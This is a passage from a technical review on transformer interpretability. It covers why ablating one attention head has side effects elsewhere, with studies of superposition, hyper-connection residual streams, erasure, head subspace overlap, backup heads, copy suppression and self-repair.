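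In another solution, head 1 attends with weights (0.9, 0.1), head 2 attends with weights (0.1, 0.9), and both write to both subspaces:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.5\,(0.9,\,0.1) + 0.5\,(0.1,\,0.9) = (0.5,\,0.5),$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.75\,(0.9,\,0.1) + 0.25\,(0.1,\,0.9) = (0.7,\,0.3).$$

The stream ends up with the same contents in both cases, and the updates for A and B do not overlap. If head 1 is removed, the model with separate heads loses its update for A and keeps the one for B. The model with shared heads loses half the update for A and three quarters of the update for B. Someone who had identified head 1 as "the head for A" would see a large and puzzling effect on B.

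The head was useful to both processes, so that effect is not interference as defined here. Only ten of the 120 dimensions are in use, so a shortage of space does not explain why heads are shared in this setting, and widening the stream would not prevent the effect.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns of all heads with what they write to a given subspace. In the example, this quantity is (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.7, 0.3) for B under either solution, although the individual heads look quite different. The subspace is therefore a better unit of analysis than the head in these models, provided one knows the subspaces. The designers of these models knew which subspaces to look for, but researchers studying a model trained on language rarely do.

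The same ambiguity exists for neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features with perpendicular directions simply because those directions do not line up with individual neurons. For language models, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers tentative evidence of shared heads. It splits attention weights into simpler parts, and most of the parts for queries and keys extend across all the heads in a layer.

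### Does a wider stream help?

There is good evidence that width limits how well a model can represent its vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to compress up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only the most common features, and the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When they reversed the setting so that it favoured feature vectors of length 1, the networks represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions. The loss was then inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

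The second result follows from the typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$ between random directions. A reader's squared error is proportional to the square of that overlap, so doubling the width halves the error. Liu and colleagues found a similar relation between width and loss in four families of open language models. They also found that among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. The benefit of superposition therefore often outweighs the interference from overlap, so training is unlikely to eliminate that overlap.

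These results are only limited evidence about ablation. The toy networks have no attention heads and no later layers through which a disturbance could spread. In the language models, many things besides width change with size. The standard design also keeps one kind of crowding constant, because a layer's heads and neurons usually grow in proportion to the stream's width. A 12-layer model of this design, such as GPT-2 small, has 60 output dimensions per stream dimension at any width.

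Nobody appears to have measured whether a wider stream reduces the side effects of removing a head. A proper test would require training several models with different stream widths but the same number and size of heads, the same MLPs and the same training text, then removing single heads and testing behaviours that the removed head does not serve. If the same number of features were active in each model, doubling the width would reduce the typical interference by 29%, according to the formula $\sqrt{k/d}$ from the previous section. The reduction would be smaller if the wider model used the extra width for more features.

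### Giving the model several streams

Some recent language models have a larger residual state without larger attention heads or MLPs. They use hyper-connections, a 2024 design that replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams of the same width. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how each attention or MLP sublayer works in this design.

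1. The sublayer forms a weighted sum of the streams, which gives a single vector of ordinary width.
2. The heads or the MLP process this vector as usual.
3. The sublayer adds the output to every stream, multiplied by a different weight for each.
4. Meanwhile, the old contents of the streams pass through a mixing matrix, which can move information from one stream to another.

If the rows of $X$ are the streams and $F$ is the computation in step 2, the update is

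$$X_{\text{new}} = H^{\text{res}} X + (H^{\text{post}})^{\top} F(H^{\text{pre}} X) .$$

For two streams $x_1$ and $x_2$, a sublayer might read $0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$, compute the output $f$, and add $0.2f$ to the first stream and $f$ to the second. If the mixing matrix keeps 95% of each stream and exchanges the other 5%, the new first stream is $0.95\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 + 0.2f$. The model learns all these weights, and they can vary from token to token.

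If a mixing matrix enlarged some signal by 10% at each of 86 sublayers, the signal would grow by a factor of about 3,600. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, prevent this by requiring the matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix can only average the streams, and the same is true of the product of any number of such matrices. To satisfy the constraint, the model rescales the rows and columns in turn several times, a procedure known as Sinkhorn–Knopp.

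In principle, extra streams can reduce interference between layers. In the example, the sublayer picks up signals from the second stream at a ninth of the strength of signals from the first. But the separation is limited because all heads in a layer share one set of reading weights and one set of writing weights, so two heads in the same layer cannot use different streams. Each head also reads a vector of ordinary width, in which signals from different streams can overlap again.

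A model's use of the extra room depends on its training. Zhao and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 284 billion parameters and four streams of width 4,096. A typical sublayer used only about two of the four streams, and the pair varied between layers. The average cosine similarity between the streams was about 0.40 after the first layer. Random vectors of that width typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the streams have a good deal in common and together provide less than four times the room of one.

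Other models use the streams even less. Zhao and colleagues cite work on much smaller hyper-connection models in which one stream dominated. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the mixing matrices of mHC and two variants ended up close to the identity matrix, so the streams barely exchanged information. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), the streams get different training objectives, which is one way to give them different roles.

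Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the routing of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by keeping only the two largest of the four writing weights for each token. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 95.8% to 58.2%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 85.4%. An intervention throughout the network can therefore damage one ability and spare another without targeting either. One possible reason is that a written solution to a mathematics problem runs to many tokens, so small errors can build up.

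The effect of removing the mixing matrices depended greatly on what replaced them. In the first 22 layers, replacing them with the identity matrix, which stops all exchange between streams, raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 41%. Replacing each matrix with its average raised it by only 0.2%. The model therefore relied heavily on a fixed pattern of exchange, and hardly at all on how that pattern varied from token to token.

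### Ablating and rescuing streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, released the first open language model with mHC and removed whole streams from it. The model has 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams of width 1,280, numbered 0 to 3. In a first run, they recorded the contents of all the streams and the weights that route information between them. In a second run, they held the routing weights fixed, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. They then restored one of the two streams from the recording and calculated how much of the damage this undid:

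$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream still removed}}{\text{KL with both removed}} .$$

Averaged over layers, restoring one stream recovered between 58% and 84% of the damage.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
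| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one makes up for much of the loss of both. They contrast this pair with streams 1 and 3, which have similar contents even though restoring stream 3 helps much more than restoring stream 1. Stream 1 is the less useful stream in every pair that includes it. The difference between streams 1 and 3 is a good reason not to infer that two parts of a model do the same job from the similarity of their contents.

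The evidence for redundancy is weaker. Restoring one stream at the layer where both were zeroed is the same as removing only the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams contribute equally, in the same direction, and neither can replace the other. Removing both then produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, so restoring either recovers 75%. If their effects on the logits are unrelated, the figure is 50%. Recoveries of 75% and 81% can therefore occur without redundancy, although the square rule is only approximate for changes as large as some of these.

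The model is also lightly trained, on about 3.2 billion tokens, and it passed a factual-knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts. Zeroing a quarter or half of the residual state is a drastic change that the model was not trained to handle. Peng and colleagues did not remove single heads or compare the model with an ordinary one, so their experiment cannot show whether extra streams make removing a head less disruptive.

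### Removing heads when the stream is split

The closest existing test of side effects comes from models that keep different kinds of information apart. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained six-layer transformers with about 20 million parameters on simple children's stories. In their split design, one stream holds the token embeddings and never changes, while all the heads and MLPs write to a second stream. The model adds the two streams to make its final prediction.

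Attention heads in this design copy information only from the unchanging stream, so removing one head cannot change what later heads copy, although it can change where they attend. Each head in a layer writes only to its own sixth of the dimensions, so the outputs of heads in the same layer do not overlap. The MLPs read the sum of both streams at full width, so interference can still occur there.

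Kerce and Fox looked for heads whose attention depended on the order of two nouns, and weakened or removed the ones that depended on it most. They then tested a different ability, connecting a pronoun with the noun that makes sense. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", for example, "it" should attend to the key. The score was the attention to the sensible noun minus the attention to the other one.

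Cohen's $d$ measures the damage as the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. It was −0.158 in the split model and −0.672 in ordinary ones, so the side effect was about a quarter as large in the split model.

The interference account predicts this result, but the comparison has a serious confound. In the split model, five heads that depend on word order are in the last two of the six layers. In the ordinary model, the two or three such heads are in the first two layers. Removing a head can affect only the heads in later layers, so removals in the ordinary model could disturb many more heads. The split model's best heads for pronouns are in its fourth and fifth layers, so removing heads after them could not affect them. A fairer comparison would remove heads from the same layers in both models. The outcome was also a difference in attention on 58 prompts, and attention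 can change without changing the model's predictions.

The split model's loss was about 5% higher than the ordinary one's. In a related paper, *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) measured how restricting what the heads share affects the loss. Their baseline already had separate streams for the outputs of the heads and the MLPs. Confining each head's values and output to its own slice of the stream raised the loss by 3.3%, and also dividing up the MLPs in the same way brought the increase to 7.9%. When they let heads exchange information through a single adjustable number for each pair and left the MLPs unrestricted, the increase was 2.5%. At least in models this small, most of what heads gain from sharing space seems replaceable. Letting MLPs combine information from the whole stream had a larger measured benefit.

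Models with the same split stream can respond differently to ablation. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) compared two models with the same split design. One was trained in the usual way, on the error in its final prediction. The other was also trained to predict the next token from the stream after every layer. Kerce then removed pairs of heads from the last layer and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed.

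| Task | Test cases | Trained on every layer's prediction | Trained on the final prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 8 | −11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +1.15 points | +0.05 points |

Kerce describes the effects as 5 to 23 times larger in the first model. The factor of 23 comes from the last row, where neither average is clearly different from zero. The first model's average there is 1.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 (a standard deviation of 6.32 over 50 cases). The difference in spread is more informative, since the other model's standard deviation was 0.63, a tenth as large. The result for capital letters is larger but comes from only eight cases. Judging by these small tests, two models with identical streams can react very differently to losing a head because of how they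 were trained.

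## Measurements of how trained language models share and clear space

In an ordinary language model, researchers have to trace a signal from the component that writes it to the components that read it. This can show whether components compete for space and whether they free it after use.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components free up space by writing the negative of an earlier signal. Janiak and colleagues looked for such erasure in gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers and a stream of width 512, trained on web text and Python code. To track how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in the stream $x$ at a later point, they defined the projection ratio:

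$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means that the stream is perpendicular to it. Suppose a head writes $(2, 0)$ and the stream is then $(2, 5)$. The ratio is 4/4, or 1. If a later head adds $(-1.8, 1)$, the stream becomes $(0.2, 6)$ and the ratio drops to 0.1. The ratio for the later head's output alone is −0.9, so that head removed 90% of what the first one wrote.

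Janiak and colleagues measured the ratio for every component on 300 samples of the training text. The most interesting case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, with both counts starting at zero). The ratio for its output stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and the median of their combined ratio was −0.907.

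Janiak and colleagues tested whether what the six heads write depends on L0H2 by subtracting L0H2's output from the heads' value inputs. The heads still attended to the same positions but no longer copied anything from L0H2. With this change, the ratio after the layer 2 heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio then fell in later layers, so other components seem to take part in the erasure too.

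These results suggest two side effects of ablation, although Janiak and colleagues did not ablate whole heads. Removing L0H2 would change the outputs of six other heads, because they would no longer have its output to cancel. Removing one of the six would leave part of L0H2's output in the stream, where it could reach layer 3 and the unembedding. Neither effect requires an accidental overlap between unrelated components.

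Erasure also distorts direct logit attribution. Janiak and colleagues calculated how much L0H2 appeared to contribute to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 texts. They did the same for the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of what L0H2 seemed to add.

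For example, the model correctly continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Direct logit attribution attributes part of this prediction to L0H2. But feeding L0H2 unrelated text hardly changed its apparent contribution, while doing the same to other high-scoring heads changed theirs greatly. L0H2 was therefore not using the sentence to predict "bottom". A constant output could still favour "bottom" on every input, but the erasing heads remove most of that output.

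It is unclear why the model erases this output. If the purpose is to save space, later components should reuse the directions that the erasing heads cleared. Janiak and colleagues did not test whether they do. Erasure could be useful even in a stream with plenty of room, because it stops a signal meant for the early layers from reaching the unembedding and raising the scores of irrelevant tokens. The study covers only one head in one small model.

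### Signs of erasure in other models

Transformers can clear and reuse space. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves this by constructing a transformer in which an MLP layer reads a stored vector and writes its negative while a parallel layer stores a new value in the same place. The proof does not show that trained language models do this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) described erasure as a hypothesis, supported by signs such as neurons that write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read.

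At least in shallow transformers, a signal can stay in the residual stream after its last use, so models do not always need to clear it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies two-layer transformers trained to sort lists. Twelve of them still sorted correctly when the first attention layer's output was deleted from the stream after the first MLP had read it, and also when the first MLP's output was deleted after the second layer had read it. Five other models failed the test.

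For larger models, the two main measures of erasure disagree about where it happens. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the direction each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes. A neuron that detects "review" as a likely next word might write more of the same direction, which they call enrichment, or its negative, which they call depletion. In all twelve models they studied, the median similarity between the two directions was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

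Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found almost the reverse in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten school mathematics problems and calculated the cosine similarity between what each layer added and what was already in the stream. The similarities were mostly positive near the start, tended to be negative through the rest of the first half of the network, and turned sharply positive around the middle. Csordás et al. interpret the negative similarities as erasure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the change from negative to positive as one measure of a model's effective depth.

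The results can both be right, because one method examines the weights of single neurons and the other the combined output of whole layers. But neither method identifies which signal a layer is erasing. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer removes a signal of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else. The cosine similarity between the layer's output and the stream is only about −0.1. A layer that shrinks the entire stream by 5% has a similarity of −1, although it removes no particular signal. Csordás and colleagues warn that if a layer erases one feature and writes another, the measure does not detect the new one.

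Saving space is a weaker explanation for erasure near the end of the model, because few layers remain to use the freed space. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late depletion instead sharpens the model's prediction.

Oskin followed signals through a model with the same design as GPT-2 small. A signal written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the end, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. The first two layers moved information about the input token out of the directions that represent tokens and into others, so erasing it from the original directions did not destroy it. None of these studies shows later components reusing the cleared directions, so the bandwidth explanation remains a conjecture.

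### Narrow channels between heads

The evidence of crowding is better in a small part of the stream that several heads use for one purpose. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the directions through which the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer a name-mover head away from "John" and towards "Mary".

They started with a score from Elhage and colleagues that measures how strongly two heads are connected. If $W_1$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $W_2$ is the one through which the later head reads, the score is

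$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Pairs of heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts using singular value decomposition. Each part reads along one direction and writes along one direction.

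The connections were now easy to see. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), one of the 64 parts was connected to the name mover far more strongly than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. An earlier head that detects repeated names was connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its parts. But the method found no narrow channel between heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy and predicting what came next.

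Merullo and colleagues checked the channels by deleting parts of heads and measuring the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected part of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. When they kept only the best-connected part of each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the part with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so the most prominent direction in a head's output can be almost irrelevant to a particular later head that reads it.

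The signal indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name, regardless of what the names are. Moving one inhibition head's output along a single line was enough to switch the name mover's attention from one name to the other.

### A subspace that fills up

Merullo and colleagues then tested lists of more than two items. Each prompt lists objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. For example, if the prompt lists "cup, pen, leash" and then "leash, cup", the answer is "pen". They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

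Moving the signal along a single line could now direct the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Using three directions, one from head 7.9 and two from head 8.6, gave much finer control. Merullo and colleagues set the signal to each point on a three-dimensional grid, with 21 values along each axis, and recorded which object the name mover attended to most. Each list position had its own region of the space. Adding an object created a new wedge-shaped region between those for the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges had become small and started to break up.

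Placing the signal in the region for the correct object raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The improvement was smaller for longer lists.

The clearest reported case of competition for one subspace comes from Merullo and colleagues, who identified the subspace, varied the number of items that had to share it, and saw its regions deteriorate at lengths where the model also performed poorly. Most other researchers only infer crowding from the number of components or features.

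But the competing signals are positions in the same list, written by heads doing the same task, so the experiment does not show that unrelated functions crowd each other out. Lack of space was also not the only cause of the errors. Placing the signal in the right region helped without adding any dimensions, so the unmodified model was not making full use of the space it had.

Larger models handle long lists better, and one with 6.9 billion parameters did well on lists of up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not establish whether these models have a larger subspace or use another method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that language models retrieve items by position, but can also look for the group that contains the item in the question or use a pointer to the answer itself. Some failures on long lists may therefore not be caused by a crowded index of positions.

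Other shared directions serve many tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, describes a set of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It finds one direction for each token in the vocabulary by calculating how a small change in the stream would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over many texts. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the stream, but they connect more broadly to the model's weights than other directions do.

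In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split the representation of each item into the part made from these shared directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the shared part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of the same size in the remainder.

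If an ablated head normally writes along directions that many later components read, many behaviours could change at once. Those changes would not count as interference, because the model uses the connections between the head and those behaviours. The size of the head's output would also be a poor predictor of the damage, since a small part of that output can have most of the effect.

### How much of the stream attention uses

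In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, the heads in one layer could exactly fill the stream (4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B) without overlapping. If space were very scarce, one might expect the heads to spread their outputs over the whole stream.

They do not. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million attention outputs from a middle layer of this model and measured how evenly they varied in different directions. Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the collected outputs, which are proportional to the standard deviation along each of the main directions, and let $p_k$ be each one's share of the total. The effective rank is

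$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

The effective rank would be 100 if the outputs varied equally along 100 directions and not at all along the others. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the stream's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same contrast in other layers and in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

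They also tested how many directions the model needs by zeroing the attention output, which raises the loss, and then restoring its strongest directions. Restoring 39.1% of the directions, or about 1,600, undid more than 99% of the increase. MLP outputs needed 95.3% for the same recovery, and the stream needed 96.9%. The remaining attention directions may still be useful, because an average over ordinary text can hide rare behaviours.

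Wang, Ge and colleagues trace much of the effect to the output matrix $W_O$, which further compresses the heads' combined output. They suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measures such overlap directly, on a scale where 0 means two heads use perpendicular subspaces.

| Model | Average overlap of heads in the same layer | Expected for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
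| GPT-2 small | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.100 | 0.031 |

The overlap was above the random level in every layer of both models. An untrained GPT-2 small matched the random level, so the additional overlap comes from training. In the trained GPT-2 small, overlap rose from about 0.15 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. In a separate small model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found weak signs that heads in one layer read from distinct subspaces but write to slightly less distinct ones.

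Training therefore brings the heads in a layer closer together. That would make sense if several heads contribute to the same signals. It also means that one cannot treat a large overlap as a measure of interference.

Other evidence suggests that the stream has room to spare. Oskin reports that his GPT-2-style model uses about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. He added two components that communicated along a random direction, and nothing else in the model was set up to read their signal. He also stored a new association in a single spare neuron, which moved the intended token from 578th to first place in the model's predictions. This edit raised the loss on other text by only a quarter of one percent.

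The gap between a stream that uses a quarter of its width and one with an effective rank of 90% may partly reflect the different models, but such figures also depend heavily on how one counts weak directions. Suppose the activations vary along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along ten of them and 1 along the other ninety. The effective rank is about 57. The participation ratio, another common measure, uses variances and gives only about 12, because the ten strong directions account for 92% of the total variance. Weak directions can still carry information, so neither number measures how much more a model could store.

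A component can still receive interference when the residual stream has spare width. In Oskin's model, about a dozen upstream components are enough to account for 90% of a neuron's net input, but when signs are ignored, it takes many thousands to account for 90% of the total size of the contributions. Most of what arrives at a neuron therefore cancels out. Removing a head could disturb that balance, although a head may supply contributions of both signs.

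### Heads with several jobs

A head can also affect two unrelated behaviours because it contributes to both, even if their subspaces are perpendicular, as in the models of Shai and colleagues. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation may then show that a head matters without showing what it does.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how many attention heads in GPT-2 small have more than one function. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of the heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. They calculated how much each head contributed to each feature, then inspected the ten features most closely associated with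 each of the 144 heads. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two things.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without using the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and predicts the strings of characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote test texts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 harmed performance the most on both tasks.

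The head also contributes to features specific to each task, which strengthens the case that it performs two tasks. The damage alone would not prove this, because interference could also raise the loss on a second task. The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on human judgments about which features are related, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a more abstract common pattern.

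Heads that appear to do the same job can also differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues took real texts in which a long phrase was repeated and changed them so that only the last word before the prediction still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Removing head 5.1 might therefore damage the copying of long phrases but leave the copying of shorter ones largely intact.

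Several heads can also share a single job. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of two language models. In Pythia-160M, each replacement had about 6,000 narrow heads instead of the original twelve, with 64 active for each token. Each narrow head can write along only one direction, so it is more likely to have a single function. About 25% of the narrow heads corresponded to work shared by several original heads. One of them, which predicts "you" in repeated phrases, was split almost equally between two original heads. If the rest of the model did not compensate, removing either of those two heads would roughly halve that signal.

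In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found similar signs in an 18-layer model. They trained a dictionary of 100,000 features to reproduce what an attention layer does. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Computations also seem to extend across layers, since a joint dictionary for layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They describe these results as preliminary.

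These methods could exaggerate the number of functions per head. They reward descriptions with few active features, which can lead them to split one general function into many specific ones. For example, He and colleagues list separate narrow heads for repeating last names, abbreviations and Italian words, although one could describe all three as induction. The count therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the functions. Head 10.2 is more convincing evidence of multiple functions than a count of features, because copying digits and completing web addresses have little obvious in common, and the ablation damaged both.

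## What happens downstream when one head or layer is removed

When an experimenter removes a head, every later component at that position receives a different input. Since 2022, researchers have measured how those components respond, first on the name task in GPT-2 small and later on ordinary text and in larger models. Most of these measurements are of the behaviour that the removed head supports. Researchers have less often removed the heads that matter for one task and tested the model on others.

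### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the first well-documented response when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write "Mary" directly into the stream. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and named them backup name movers.

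The backups are already active in the intact model, where four of them closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subject of each clause and copies the second "John". Removing the name movers therefore changed the output of heads that normally do several different things, and someone who knew only their usual behaviour might have called the change unrelated.

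Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so training favors models that still work when parts are missing.

### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name, so they seem to hurt the model's performance. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more general function for head 10.7. When earlier components predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", for example, it lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

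Evidence for copy suppression comes from both the head's weights and ordinary web text. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Removing the head should therefore have two effects that look unrelated but come from the same function: it should help on the name task and hurt wherever the model is too likely to repeat earlier tokens.

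Copy suppression also explains part of the model's recovery when the name movers are missing. Without them, the stream contains a weaker prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal. Suppose a negative head's contribution went from −1.5 to −0.7 while the contributions of all later heads together rose by 2.0. That head would account for 0.8 of the 2.0, or 40%. In the actual model, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the rise.

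When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing name movers therefore makes the negative heads attend to "Mary" less, so they suppress it less, and makes the backup heads attend to it more, so they copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference.

McDougall and colleagues also asked which part of the name movers' output the later heads respond to. They split the change in that output into the part along the unembedding direction for "Mary" and the part perpendicular to it, then passed only one part to the queries of the later heads. For most backup heads, leaving out the "Mary" direction made little difference, so these heads must be responding to something else that the name movers write. The experiment does not show whether this is a signal with a function, such as a mark that the name has already been copied,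 or a by-product that the backups happen to pick up.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same kind of response in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, using replacement values from 15 other prompts. For each ablation, they recorded how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

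McGrath and colleagues expected that removing a layer would lower the leading token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the removal could also disrupt later layers that depend on that layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In their examples, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less.

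At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributed 2.0 directly to the logit, removing it would typically lower the logit by about 0.6. The stronger attention layer accounted for more of the recovery when the ablated layer was early, and the MLPs for more when it was late. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the recovery came from the MLPs, and the layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the response.

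The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for these responses, though it could strengthen them in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way. They also list superposition as a possible explanation but did not test it.

When a whole layer of attention heads was removed, one other attention layer took over, and the rest contributed almost exactly what they had before. If removing a component disturbed everything that shares the stream with it, many of those contributions should have changed. This is some of the best evidence against widespread disruption, but it covers only one token's logit at the end of the prompt. A layer's output could change considerably in directions perpendicular to that token's unembedding row without affecting the measurement.

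### Single heads on ordinary text

Because factual prompts and whole layers are special cases, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token.

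Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ablation replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero. The direct effect then changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

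In models of every size tested, many heads in the later layers had positive self-repair on average. The repair was almost always partial, but it varied greatly from token to token for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, such as head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to how much ablating the head there hurt the model's prediction.

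Removing a head also changes the final normalisation, which causes part of the repair without any later head or MLP. For example, heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B are partly repaired even though no other head or MLP comes after them, because the model's attention heads and MLP work in parallel.

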